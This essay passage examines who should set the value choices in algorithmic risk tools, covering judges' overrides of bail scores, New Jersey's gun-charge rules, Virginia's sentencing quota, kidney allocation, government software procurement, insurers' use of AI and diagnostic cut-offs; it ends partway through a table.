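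This reply doesn't seem to save the charge that risk scores make law mechanical. A mandatory sentencing grid leaves a judge less discretion than an advisory score does, whatever philosophers have usually meant by formalism. A score also doesn't determine the sentence, since a 30% risk is compatible with probation or with ten years in prison. The charge would apply in a state that tied sentences directly to scores.

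The comparison gives more support to Pruss's point about crime control. The guidelines' drafters couldn't agree on whether the purpose of punishment is to give offenders what they deserve or to prevent crime. They let judges count criminal history but excluded characteristics such as age, which have little moral significance, even where these predicted reoffending. COMPAS uses some of the kinds of facts they excluded. Pruss accepts that judges considered the risk of reoffending before these tools existed, based on clinical impressions, so how far the scores have shifted sentencing is an empirical question. A court could limit the shift by basing the maximum sentence on what the offender deserves and using risk only to go below it.

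All of this matters more if judges defer to the scores. Pruss suspects that overworked judges are prone to automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more authority than similar advice from a person. That would undermine the Wisconsin court's assumption that a score is one factor among many. But judges often depart from scores. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that judges who saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) followed them 70% of the time, and that several recent studies found frequent overrides. A judge may agree with a recommendation for independent reasons, so the 70% figure doesn't by itself measure automation bias.

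### Are judges' departures values or mistakes?

A judge who overrides a score may have information the tool didn't use, may have misjudged the risk, or may accept the estimate but care more about something else. The court file often doesn't show which of these happened.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and others, is the best-known attempt to find judges' mistakes. It compared judges' bail decisions in New York City with an algorithm's predictions of who would miss court. The judges released many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones. Using the algorithm could have improved on their predictions while reducing both the number of people jailed and racial disparities.

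Researchers can't see how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but comparing judges helps them estimate it. The most lenient fifth of New York's judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. If courts assign cases more or less at random, the behaviour of defendants whom only lenient judges release gives some idea of what would have happened if the strict judges had released more.

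The gap in leniency could reflect values, since a judge who cares more about liberty will release more people. But if defendants differed only in risk, even a very lenient judge would release the safest first. A judge who jails a safer defendant and releases a riskier one is therefore misjudging the risk or pursuing some other aim.

Judges often have aims other than court attendance. Suppose one defendant has a 10% chance of missing court and is charged with beating a partner, while another has a 40% chance and is charged with shoplifting. A judge who jails only the first has jailed the person more likely to attend court, but may have jailed the more dangerous one. Calling that decision a mistake based on court attendance alone would be an example of what Ludwig and Mullainathan call omitted payoff bias. They add that judges have information the algorithms lack. Researchers can reduce the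 problem by checking several outcomes. If a judge jails people who are lower risk on every outcome the law allows judges to consider, and releases people who are higher risk on all of them, the judge's values become a much less plausible explanation.

Some influences on judges have no plausible defence. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite research finding that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team, and that the effect was larger among judges who had studied there.

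A judge who departs from the risk score can also be acting on a value that they have no right to apply. If judges held everyone to the same standard, black and white defendants whom they only just decided to release should be rearrested at similar rates. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study in which the rate was lower for black defendants, which suggests that judges required them to pose less risk before releasing them.

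Pruss cites Kentucky studies by Megan Stevenson and Alex Albright in which judges were more likely to override a low-risk assessment with harsher bail conditions when the defendant was black. The judges overrode the tool selectively, so this doesn't look like simple automation bias. They may have known facts that the score left out, but someone would have to show that those facts justified the difference.

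In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright finds that recommendations influence judges separately from predictions. In a natural experiment, bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks recommendations may work by changing the consequences judges face for their decisions, since a judge who follows advice to release someone can point to that advice if the person is arrested again. Some of the harsher decisions made without a recommendation may therefore have reflected fear of blame rather than a belief that the defendant was dangerous or a low opinion of liberty.

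*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) is the most direct study of overrides. It develops ways to measure the accuracy of bail decisions even though outcomes are missing for jailed defendants. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had picked cases to override at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

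The better judges seemed to use information that the algorithm didn't have, and Angelova and colleagues found them less likely to overreact to highly salient events. According to *Man and machine*, the study covered 62 judges, so the better group had only about six members, too few for firm conclusions about what makes a good override.

Overrides that look random needn't be careless. If a judge releases parents of young children whatever their scores, those decisions will look random to anyone who checks only for later misconduct. But this probably doesn't explain most of the 90%. Few judges would defend overreacting to a recent shocking case, and the better judges improved fairness without losing accuracy.

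Virginia offers a more convincing example of judges applying a value. Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges there departed from risk scores in ways that limited the longer sentences young people would otherwise have received. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, but many people think it lowers blame. A judge who discounts the score for a 19-year-old may be right about the risk and still refuse to punish someone more for being young.

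Recommendations can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to prediction. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a trial of the PSA that randomised whether the judge saw the score in each case. The results suggest that the PSA's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. How harsh they need to be depends on how much weight each kind of error deserves. If local policy sets those weights badly, a judge who is more lenient than the recommendation is correcting the policy, not the risk estimate.

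### Does seeing a score change what people care about?

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested the assumption made so far, that a risk score adds information without changing the judge's values. They suspected that putting a number on risk would make people care more about avoiding it, at the expense of other aims.

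A simple comparison of decisions made with and without a risk score can't show why they differ. If people detain more defendants after seeing scores, they may have become more afraid of risk, or they may have learned that the defendants were riskier than they had thought. Asking everyone to estimate the risk before deciding would help separate the two explanations, but it would also draw attention to risk, even in the group without scores.

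Green and Chen therefore had some participants estimate risk and others make decisions. They recruited Americans online in May 2020 and analysed results from 2,140 of them. About half considered whether to release defendants before trial, and the rest considered whether the government should approve home improvement loans. In each setting, they randomly assigned participants to see a risk score or not. A quarter of the participants estimated the risk for 40 people each, with a bonus for accuracy based on the Brier score. The others made decisions about 30 people each. The risk scores ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten and came without a recommendation.

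Everyone in a setting saw cases from the same pool of 300. For each case, Green and Chen averaged the estimates of participants who had seen the score, and separately of those who hadn't. They used these averages as the "perceived risk" for the people making decisions. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds of detention or rejection = a + b × r + c × s + d × r × s

Here r is the perceived risk, and s is 1 if participants saw the score and 0 if they didn't. If scores only improved people's estimates, c and d should both be zero, because two people who perceived the same risk would make the same decision with or without a score. Neither setting fitted that prediction:

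| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, with score | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| 50% | 56% | 61% | 24% | 46% |
| 70% | 81% | 90% | 51% | 75% |

In the pretrial cases, people's decisions depended more on risk when they saw the score. They detained fewer people below a perceived risk of about 42% and more people above it. In the loan cases, people who saw the score rejected more applicants at every level of perceived risk than those who didn't.

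Risk scores made participants' estimates more accurate in both settings. In the loan cases, they also lowered the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. In Green and Chen's simulation, rejections would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9% if participants had kept their original attitude to risk. With the change in attitude, rejections rose to 23.2%, so low-income applicants would have gained nothing from the better estimates.

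The pretrial results are more mixed than the study's warnings about racial disparity suggest. In the simulations, the change in how people used risk lowered detention by 3.0 percentage points for black defendants and 4.9 for white defendants, which widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight one gives to the gap relative to the total number of people in jail.

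Participants didn't seem to notice any change. Those who had seen scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't, and the two groups gave similar answers about how much risk, liberty and other aims should count.

These results could have other explanations. In the pretrial cases, people who see the same number probably agree more closely about the risk, so their decisions would follow the average estimate more closely even if nobody's priorities had changed. Green and Chen concede that the pretrial pattern alone would also fit greater confidence in the estimates. They answer that participants didn't report more confidence, and that the effect on defendants would be the same either way. That is true, but the explanation still matters, because a judge who trusts a better estimate isn't changing the law's balance between safety and liberty.

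Green and Chen rely more on the loan results, because greater confidence can't easily explain more rejections at every level of risk. But participants may just have been bad at putting numbers on risk. Without a score, they estimated the average risk of default at 38.5%, when about 15% of the applicants in the sample had defaulted. The participants making decisions never had to give a number, and may have acted on a vaguer and lower sense of risk. If so, the score corrected the estimates but left the decisions roughly unchanged.

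Green and Chen reject the idea that the two groups of participants saw the risks differently. They note that nearly half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell were no less likely to be rejected when participants saw the score. But that could also happen if participants had overstated almost everyone's risk when asked for a number, while the scores made some applicants seem worse than others.

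The participants were also members of the public, not judges or loan officers. Green and Chen do describe an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. The experiment didn't measure how risky the judges thought the defendants were, so it doesn't show whether the assessment changed their values or their estimates of risk.

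Before adopting a risk-scoring tool, a county should test whether the scores make its own judges give safety more weight than the law does. If they do, adopting the tool would change the county's policy without a vote.

### What judges would have to write down

To tell a value-based override from a mistake, a reviewer needs to know what the judge believed about the risk as well as what the judge decided. Kentucky's House Bill 463 requires judges to follow the tool's recommendation or record a reason for departing from it. (*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly places the law in Kansas.) In *Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to go further and discuss a tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. But a judge could do all this without saying whether an override rested on a different estimate of the risk or a different value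 judgement.

A more useful record would include the judge's own rough estimate of the risk, made before seeing the score, and any facts that the tool had missed or got wrong. It would also give the reasons for the decision other than risk. Each kind of explanation calls for a different check:

| The judge's explanation | How a reviewer could test it |
|---|---|
| The file is wrong or incomplete | Correct the file and see whether the score changes |
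| This person is less risky than the score suggests | See whether people released for this reason have fewer new arrests than their scores predicted |
| The score may be right, but something else matters more | Ask whether the law allows the reason, and whether the judge applies it to everyone |

Suppose a judge releases 200 defendants whose scores imply a 40% chance of a new arrest. For 100 of them, the judge writes that a steady job lowers the risk to 20%. For the other 100, the judge accepts the 40% but writes that detention would leave young children without a carer. If police later arrest 40 people in each group, the judge underestimated the risk for the first group. The judge expected the arrests in the second group, so they don't show a mistake. Someone could still object that the children's interests didn't justify the risk, but that is a disagreement about values.

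When a judge overrides the score to detain someone, the decision is harder to check, because a reviewer would have to compare the people in jail with similar defendants whom other judges released.

Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a project in Essex County, New Jersey, in which judges wrote down their estimates of reoffending risk for 960 defendants in 1977 and 1978. Twenty years later, those estimates had a correlation of only about 0.2 with actual reoffending. Without the written estimates, nobody could have told how much of the judges' severity came from poor forecasts.

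Written reasons can mislead, though. In the war crimes experiment with federal judges, the defendant's character influenced the decisions more than precedent did, yet according to Pruss, the judges appealed only to legal principles in their written reasons. Reviewers should therefore look for patterns over many cases and not take each explanation at face value. If a judge cites family responsibilities for white parents but rarely for black parents, those responsibilities don't fully explain the judge's decisions.

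Asking judges for an estimate could also make them think about risk more than they otherwise would, which is the problem Green and Chen were worried about. But they also cite earlier research in which making a prediction before seeing the tool's prediction modestly improved accuracy and fairness. A county could ask for estimates in a random sample of cases and see whether judges detain people more often in those cases. Sampling would also save time, which matters because many bail hearings last only a few minutes.

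Researchers can also study what people say while they are deciding. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. The final decisions alone wouldn't easily have revealed that. Judges usually decide alone, so a similar study in court would have to rely on what they say at the hearing or write soon afterwards.

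These records would be useful even when no judge has made a mistake. If judges across a county keep releasing parents of young children against the recommendation and give the same lawful reason each time, the county should consider writing that reason into its release policy.

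## Which choices belong to lawmakers and officials, and which may firms make?

A judge who releases a parent of young children against a tool's recommendation decides how much risk is acceptable in one case, while a county that writes this exception into its policy decides it for all such parents. A legislature can make the same kind of choice by setting a quota, and a software firm can make it by printing "high risk" beside a score. Judges, counties, legislatures and firms follow different procedures and answer to different people, so it matters who makes the choice and whether others can see it.

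### A local policy for a national score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) separates this choice from the prediction more clearly than most tools, because each county writes its own release matrix. According to APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a local team fills in a grid that assigns a release level to each pair of scores, then lists the conditions for each level, such as a monthly check-in.

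The guide suggests a team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, court and jail staff, and people who work with victims. Former defendants aren't on the list, although APPR's *Promoting Success* recommends that community members take part.

The team can also depart from the scores. Someone with no record who faces a serious violent charge usually scores low, so many counties tell judges to consider stricter conditions for such charges whatever the score. Counties also differ in how they treat the PSA's flag for a new violent arrest. Under the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the flag raises a defendant's risk level by one. In New Jersey, court staff make a preliminary recommendation against release if the defendant has the flag and the current charge is violent.

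APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) advises that a matrix should never include detention. Under the guide, a judge should decide on detention by legal criteria after a hearing, and use the matrix only after choosing release. New Jersey's matrix includes detention, and several institutions have disputed when it should apply.

### Gun charges in New Jersey

New Jersey largely replaced money bail with a system based on risk in January 2017, after voters approved a constitutional amendment allowing pretrial detention. The legislature wrote the law, but a consultant provided the framework for turning PSA scores into recommendations. According to a committee report from the New Jersey Courts, she was working for the Arnold Foundation, the private foundation that had created the PSA.

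Within months, the state's attorney general wanted more people accused of gun crimes kept in jail. The New Jersey Attorney General's *AG letter asking for bail reform changes* asked the courts to change the framework, and also to count certain gun and car-chase offences as "violent" within the PSA. Changing the framework would not alter the prediction. The second request was more troubling because redefining violence would change what the flag predicts, so earlier tests of its accuracy would no longer apply, and a policy about guns would look like a finding about risk.

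The state Supreme Court changed the framework in May 2017. New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Approves Changes to Pretrial Release Recommendations for Gun Crimes* reports that staff would now recommend against release for 13 weapons charges. The decision followed talks between court administrators, the attorney general's office and the public defender's office.

The attorney general could change the instructions to prosecutors without involving the court. Under the New Jersey Attorney General's *Attorney General Strengthens Bail Reform Directive* (2017), prosecutors would normally seek detention for the more serious crimes at a new-arrest score of 4, rather than the 5 required by the earlier directive.

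Defendants then challenged the framework. New Jersey Courts' *State v. Hassan Travis* (2017) concerned whether the framework's list of charges had wrongly added to the crimes for which the legislature presumed detention. In 2018 the New Jersey Supreme Court revised its rule so that a recommendation based only on the charge couldn't justify detention by itself, except for crimes on the legislature's list.

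In 2022 the legislature responded to concern about guns by passing a law. *Directive #08-22* (Grant, 2022) told the state's judges that staff must now recommend against release for specified gun charges, and that a judge may treat that recommendation as enough to overcome the presumption of release. The prosecution must still prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be enough.

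Under the New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), staff check for certain gun charges before they use the risk scores, so a defendant with the lowest possible scores can still receive "No Release Recommended". A legislature may decide that some charges matter more than a forecast, but a recommendation made on that basis is not evidence that the defendant is dangerous.

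### Virginia's 25%

As part of a sentencing reform in 1994, Virginia's lawmakers told a new commission to build a risk tool and to find out whether the state could send 25% of certain offenders to alternative sanctions. The Code of Virginia's *§ 17.1-803. Powers and duties* still contains the instruction, with the condition that the commission show "due regard for public safety needs".

Virginia's sentencing commission studied 1,500 people who had served time for property and drug crimes, and defined reoffending as a new felony conviction within three years. It revised its risk assessment tool in 2001 after a pilot. *Integration of Offender Recidivism Risk Assessment into Virginia Sentencing* (Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, 2008) explains that the commission set the cut-off at 35 points or fewer so that 25% of prison-bound offenders would qualify for an alternative. The legislature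 accepted the commission's plan to use the tool statewide.

A quota fixes how many people benefit, not how much risk is acceptable. If every offender became twice as likely to reoffend, the lowest-risk 25% would still qualify. In 2003 the legislature returned to the question of risk and asked the commission to look for more offenders who posed little danger. The first three columns below come from the commission's figures, and the last follows from them by simple arithmetic:

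| Highest score that qualifies | Share of offenders who qualify | Reconviction rate of everyone who qualifies | Approximate rate of those added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 25% | 12.4% | |
| 38 | 33% | 13.6% | 18% |
| 39 | 38% | 16.0% | 31% |
| 40 | 41% | 18.8% | 55% |

The commission recommended 38, which it expected to add 511 people a year without a significant increase in the reconviction rate. The average rate rose by only about one percentage point, but roughly 18% of the people added would have a new conviction. Stopping at 38 makes sense for someone who would accept an 18% risk but not a 31% one. Legislators who looked only at the averages may not have realised they were making that choice. The legislature approved the change, which took effect in July 2004.

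The quota also left the commission to decide which facts could count. In the 2001 version, a man received 8 points for his sex, 13 for being under 30, 9 for having no regular job, and 6 for being at least 26 and never married. A 28-year-old man who fitted all four descriptions had 36 points before anyone considered his crime or his record. A first drug offence raised his score to 39, above both the old cut-off and the new one. If he had married, he would have scored 33 and qualified under both.

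The American Civil Liberties Union urged legislators to block the tool in 2001, partly because it punished people for who they were instead of what they had done. The tool only recommended leniency, and judges could ignore it, but an unmarried man who missed out on leniency could still spend time in prison that a married man avoided. After a study between 2010 and 2012, the commission recommended replacing the tool with a new one for drug offenders and another for larceny and fraud.

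Judges make the final choice. In the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's 2025 annual report, 49% of the 4,225 eligible offenders qualified for an alternative to prison, nearly twice lawmakers' original goal of 25%. Judges gave an alternative to about half of those who qualified, or 24% of the total, which is close to that goal. In about a third of these cases, the alternative included a jail term of under a year.

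Virginia uses risk scores to recommend longer sentences for sex offences. A high score raises the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%. In one type of rape case, the largest increase moves it from about 14 years to about 58. A legislature's approval of a risk tool for one purpose doesn't extend to another.

### Who gets a kidney

Patients had more say in how the United States allocates kidneys. A 1984 law created a national computer system for matching donated organs to patients. People waiting for transplants, recipients, donors and their families must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves its rules. In 2003 the organisation running the system began to rewrite the rules for kidneys. Under the old rules, a kidney that could last for decades often went to someone with few years to live.

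*Voices in the Code*, by David Robinson, describes what happened next. The Russell Sage Foundation says the book draws on interviews and unpublished archives. Robinson gives a shorter account in a talk with Rosenblat, *Databite No. 140*. The first proposal would have ranked patients by the years of life they stood to gain. In a simulation, the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties tripled, while the share going to people over 50 fell by about half.

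At a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007, Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer, spoke against the proposal. He had an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys. He argued that someone who had delayed kidney failure by looking after himself would lose priority under the proposal because he was no longer young. The committee later dropped it.

A second proposal gave the best 20% of kidneys to the patients likely to live longest, and matched the rest to patients close to the donor's age. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) reports that the government objected that this would break the law against age discrimination. The final version, from December 2014, kept the plan for the best 20% but went back mostly to waiting time for the others. (Stanford HAI's account reverses these two rules.) It also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis rather than from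 the day a patient joined the list, which helped people who had struggled to see a specialist. The gap between racial groups in the chance of a transplant narrowed greatly.

It is hard to know how much Grawe's speech mattered. Robinson also credits the simulation, because it made the effect on older patients clear, and the age-discrimination law would have limited the committee even if no patient had spoken. Still, Grawe gave a reason that could not be read from a chart of life-years, and the committee had to answer it in public.

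In ten years of argument, people also overlooked important questions. Donated organs went first to patients in the same geographical zone, and the zone affected a patient's chances more than any other factor that wasn't supposed to matter. Robinson found that hardly anyone had discussed it. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New York patient who needed a lung, sued because an organ from nearby New Jersey could go to someone less ill, and within days the transplant system stopped using the zones for lungs. *Is the patient Black?* (Durham, 2025) describes another problem, a race-based calculation that delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years. It estimated their kidney function as higher than that of other patients with the same test result, so they qualified for the waiting list later.

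A newer plan would combine all the factors into one score. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Committee Update* says this would let people see how much weight each factor carries. However, people can only debate the weights of factors that someone thought to include.

### When the choice comes with the software

In these three cases, outsiders can find out who made the main choices, but this is harder when a supplier makes them. A court that acts on the "medium" and "high" labels in COMPAS adopts the developer's view of how much risk deserves concern, although no legislature or judge may have considered that view.

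Choices like this can look like technical details. *The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick et al., 2023) examines the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which academic researchers built for a county in Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible child neglect, the tool helps hotline staff decide whether to investigate. It estimates the chance that the county will remove a child from home within two years, and gives a score from 1 to 20.

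Each child has a separate estimate, but the household gets the highest one. Suppose that every child has a 10% chance of an estimate high enough to trigger an investigation. If the estimates were independent, a family with four children would have a 34% chance of triggering one. Siblings' estimates are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, but larger families still face more scrutiny. The data can't settle whether the county should use the highest estimate or an average. It could defend the highest because one child in danger is reason enough to visit, or an average to avoid investigating families just for being large.

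Gerchick and colleagues also criticise the use of facts that a family can never change, such as whether someone was ever on juvenile probation. Allegheny County has been more open than most: it published documents about the tool, commissioned an ethics review and held public meetings. But parents at those meetings could have objected to the household rule only if they knew about it.

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) trace the problem to how governments buy software. *Procurement as Policy* argues that agencies treat a machine-learning system as an ordinary product, even though its design includes decisions that would normally count as policy. If an agency wrote the same decisions into a regulation, it would usually have to publish a draft, invite comments and give reasons, none of which a purchase normally requires. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to use similar procedures for the parts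 of a system that set policy, and to buy systems whose assumptions officials can see and challenge.

This would be slow if it applied to every setting, but a county could limit it to the settings that change who gets flagged. Its contract could require the supplier to show how many people each possible cut-off would affect, and let the county change the cut-off without paying for a new version.

A government buying a predictive tool also needs to ask for evidence that it predicts accurately, because a tool that passes a bias audit might be equally useless for everyone. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, observes that suppliers of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether the products predict job performance. One such product gave a candidate a much higher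 score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview.

### What a government may hand over

The US Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an "inherently governmental function" as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The definition covers using discretion in applying federal authority and "the making of value judgments in making decisions for the Federal Government".

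A federal agency that let a contractor decide how many wrongful refusals of a benefit were acceptable would seem to break this rule. But the Act says the term doesn't normally include gathering information for officials or giving them advice and recommendations. A contractor may therefore recommend a cut-off if an official makes the decision. If the official approves the contractor's default cut-off without knowing what it implies, the agency has followed the wording of the rule but not served its purpose.

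The rule applies only to the federal government, so it doesn't stop a county from adopting a supplier's risk labels. It was also written with contractors' employees in mind, not software that federal employees run themselves.

Coglianese and Lehr (2017) ask in *Regulating by Robot* whether federal agencies may delegate decisions to machine learning at all. They conclude that agencies generally can under existing law. Their reasoning on delegation goes roughly like this:

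1. Congress may give agencies power to decide if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them.
2. Courts are more suspicious when the power goes to private parties, who may use it for their own benefit.
3. An algorithm has no interests of its own and pursues the objective that people give it.
4. So an agency that sets the objective, within the limits set by Congress, hasn't given its power away.

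Coglianese and Lehr add that officials would have to be unusually precise about their aims, because an algorithm needs a mathematical objective. This could be an advantage, since people can agree on a phrase like "due regard for public safety" while disagreeing about what it requires, and their disagreement would become clear when they had to choose a number.

The third step is true of the algorithm but not of the company that sells it. The company may prefer a cut-off that produces fewer embarrassing headlines, or a target that it already has the data to predict. The argument is therefore much stronger for an agency that writes its own objective than for one that buys it from a company.

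### What firms may decide in their own business

A private firm has more freedom because it normally risks its own money. Suppose a lender earns $500 if a customer repays a loan and loses $4,500 if the customer doesn't. It breaks even at a 10% chance of default, so lending to anyone below that is profitable on average. A cautious lender could stop at 5%, and a legislature would have no obvious reason to object.

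The calculation leaves out the applicant's needs, which may include a car to get to work. We usually accept this because a lender doesn't owe everyone a loan and another lender might say yes. Those reasons are weaker if all the lenders buy the same score, because one firm's cut-off or choice of data could then shut a person out of the whole market.

The law also restricts lenders' choices. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics, and requires them to give reasons for refusing credit. European data-protection law limits automated credit scoring. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged, among other things, that Earnest's model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by counting the average default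 rate at an applicant's college. That rate may well help to predict default, but the dispute was about whether a lender may hold it against an applicant who has never missed a payment.

Health insurers have a weaker claim than lenders to decide for themselves how to weigh wrong refusals against wrong approvals. A lender can turn a stranger away, but an insurer has already taken the patient's money and promised to pay for necessary care. The patient usually can't switch insurers in the middle of an illness and bears most of the harm of a wrong refusal.

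Suppose a treatment costs an insurer $10,000. Only one in ten refused patients appeals, but every appeal succeeds, so refusing costs the insurer $1,000 on average. A system that minimised the insurer's costs would refuse everyone, even patients who were certain to be entitled to the treatment. Predicting who is entitled more accurately wouldn't change that. The insurer would have to give weight to the patient's loss, or regulators would have to make wrongful refusals expensive.

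Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?* (2025) reports a small demonstration by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School. GPT-4 recommended treating a short boy with low growth hormone levels and no clear cause when prompted to act as a children's hormone specialist, but gave a scientific-sounding case for refusing treatment when prompted to act as an insurer's representative. This was one case with an older model, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. It does show that a patient refused treatment on medical grounds can't tell from the stated reason alone whose interests shaped it.

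Harvard Magazine also reports that UnitedHealthcare has more than 1,000 AI applications, and that a 2023 class action accused it of using a flawed algorithm to deny claims. The lawsuit doesn't prove the accusation, but the sums involved are a reason for outside checks. Kohane estimates that a 3% fall in approvals across the whole system could redirect billions of dollars.

Kohane thinks ethical leadership by doctors matters more than regulation. Doctors know more about necessary care than most regulators, but many work for hospitals that also gain or lose money from these decisions. A reasonable division would let insurers automate approvals, look for duplicate bills and choose their own software, while public rules and the contract determine what counts as necessary care and how many wrongful refusals are tolerable.

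### Legislators, experts or the people affected?

For public decisions, elected bodies have a strong claim to choose the aims and the limits, because voters can remove their members and a rule is legitimate only if someone with authority sets it. But legislators have a reason to give too much weight to mistaken releases, which make the news, since needless detentions rarely do. Few defendants have the influence to correct this. Courts can protect them from the worst results, as the New Jersey Supreme Court did when it limited recommendations based only on the charge. Before choosing a cut-off, a legislature could also commission a survey like Stevenson and Mayson's, which asked people to compare the harm of jail with the harm of crime.

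Legislators also control the budget, which can change the effect of a rule they left to others. Moon and Guha show that when an agency serves the highest-ranked people first, the relative gap between two social groups' chances of help can grow without limit as money runs out, even if staff treat everyone at the same rank equally. A legislature that cuts the budget should therefore review the ranking.

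Expert agencies can work out such effects better than most legislators can, but they may present a political choice as a technical one. Narayanan argues that this happened in much of the work on fair algorithms, where researchers and campaigners recast arguments about redistribution as technical problems, which seemed to avoid a political fight. But how strongly to correct for inequality is a question of values, and people who disagree with the answer will resist it once they notice. Virginia's procedure in 2003 and 2004 was better in this respect because the commission worked out what each cut-off would do and the legislature approved one.

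The people affected, like Grawe, know things that both groups may miss. But Himmelreich (2023) argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* that wider public participation is usually the wrong remedy. He objects that many uses of AI don't exercise the kind of power that needs democratic permission, and that participation duplicates existing institutions. He adds that participation takes time and money, which some people have much less of than others, that it can overlook important moral problems, and that it doesn't address the injustices that lead people to call for it.

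The first objection is much stronger for a film recommendation than for a bail decision, where the state uses force. The other objections apply strongly to the kidney case. The process took a decade and included little discussion of geography. It mainly involved people who had already reached the transplant system, not those whose doctors never referred them.

An earlier experiment, in the 1960s, went worse. A Seattle hospital with only a few dialysis machines asked a committee of local laypeople to choose among medically suitable patients. Robinson says the committee seemed to favour men with incomes and families to support. Letting the public choose between named individuals invites that kind of judgement, so it is safer to ask them about a rule before anyone knows whom it will help.

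Himmelreich wants to make the agencies and officials that already make decisions more democratic. He doesn't want to leave AI to experts, but he also wouldn't ask more people to take part in more decisions. The kidney network's reserved board seats are arguably an example, since they gave patients votes inside an existing institution. APPR's local teams could do the same by reserving seats for former defendants.

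### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson proposes a stricter separation in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013). Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would forecast which policies would raise it. People would bet on the measure's value if a proposal passed and on its value if the proposal failed. The system would cancel trades on whichever option didn't happen. If market prices clearly showed that traders expected the proposal to raise welfare, it would become law.

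A county could apply the idea to a cut-off. Suppose its council counts each day a defendant spends in jail as 1 point of harm and each serious assault as 30. Traders expect a cut-off of 5 to produce 6,000 days in jail and 100 assaults, or 9,000 points. They expect a cut-off of 4 to produce 9,000 days and 80 assaults, or 11,400 points. The county would adopt the cut-off of 5 because its total is lower. If the council had counted each assault as 300 points, the totals would be 36,000 for a cut-off of 5 and 33,000 for a cut-off of 4, so the county would adopt the cut-off of 4 on the same forecasts.

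Traders who were wrong would lose money, so they would have a reason to be honest that a consultant or campaigner may lack. Critics worry that a rich person could push the price towards a favoured policy. Hanson replies that such a person would offer easy profits to better-informed traders, whose bets would push the price back. That is plausible for a large market but less so for a county's market, where hardly anyone may bother to trade.

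The forecasts can also mislead without any manipulation. Suppose the county would choose the stricter cut-off only during a crime wave. Traders would then expect more assaults under that cut-off even if it prevented some, because they are predicting how many assaults will happen if the county adopts it, not how many it would cause or prevent. The forecasts would also leave out any harm missing from the council's measure, such as a child's loss of a parent, for the same reason that a hospital's cost predictions left out untreated illness.

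Hanson's proposal would make the council publish the figure of 30, so that voters could argue about it. The council could publish it without a betting market by including it in its release policy and asking its own analysts for the forecasts.

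## When the choice belongs to the person affected, can a machine make it for them?

A county's release policy has to apply to everyone, so a public body must choose it. Medicine often leaves more room for individual choice, because the harm of either error falls mainly on one person. In breast screening, the same woman would bear the pain and worry of a needless biopsy or the harm of a missed cancer. Two women with the same 8% chance of cancer could make opposite decisions about a biopsy and both be right.

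### Cut-offs that leave out the patient

In 2022 the philosophers Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and Anya Plutynski and the biomedical engineer Abhinav Jha argued that developers shouldn't build fixed cut-offs into diagnostic software. Many systems that read medical images estimate the probability of disease, then use a built-in cut-off to turn that probability into advice. Patients differ in how bad they consider a missed disease and a false alarm, so a single cut-off chosen by a programmer ignores their values.

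Birch and colleagues conclude that clinicians should receive either the probability itself or a recommendation tailored to the patient's values. They compare six ways of running breast screening:

| Pathway | What the AI does | What the clinician does | Do the patient's values count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates the probability | Makes a recommendation that fits the patient's values | Yes |
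| B | Makes a recommendation that fits the patient's values | Accepts or overturns it | Yes |
| C | Estimates the probability | Makes a recommendation without knowing the patient's values | No |
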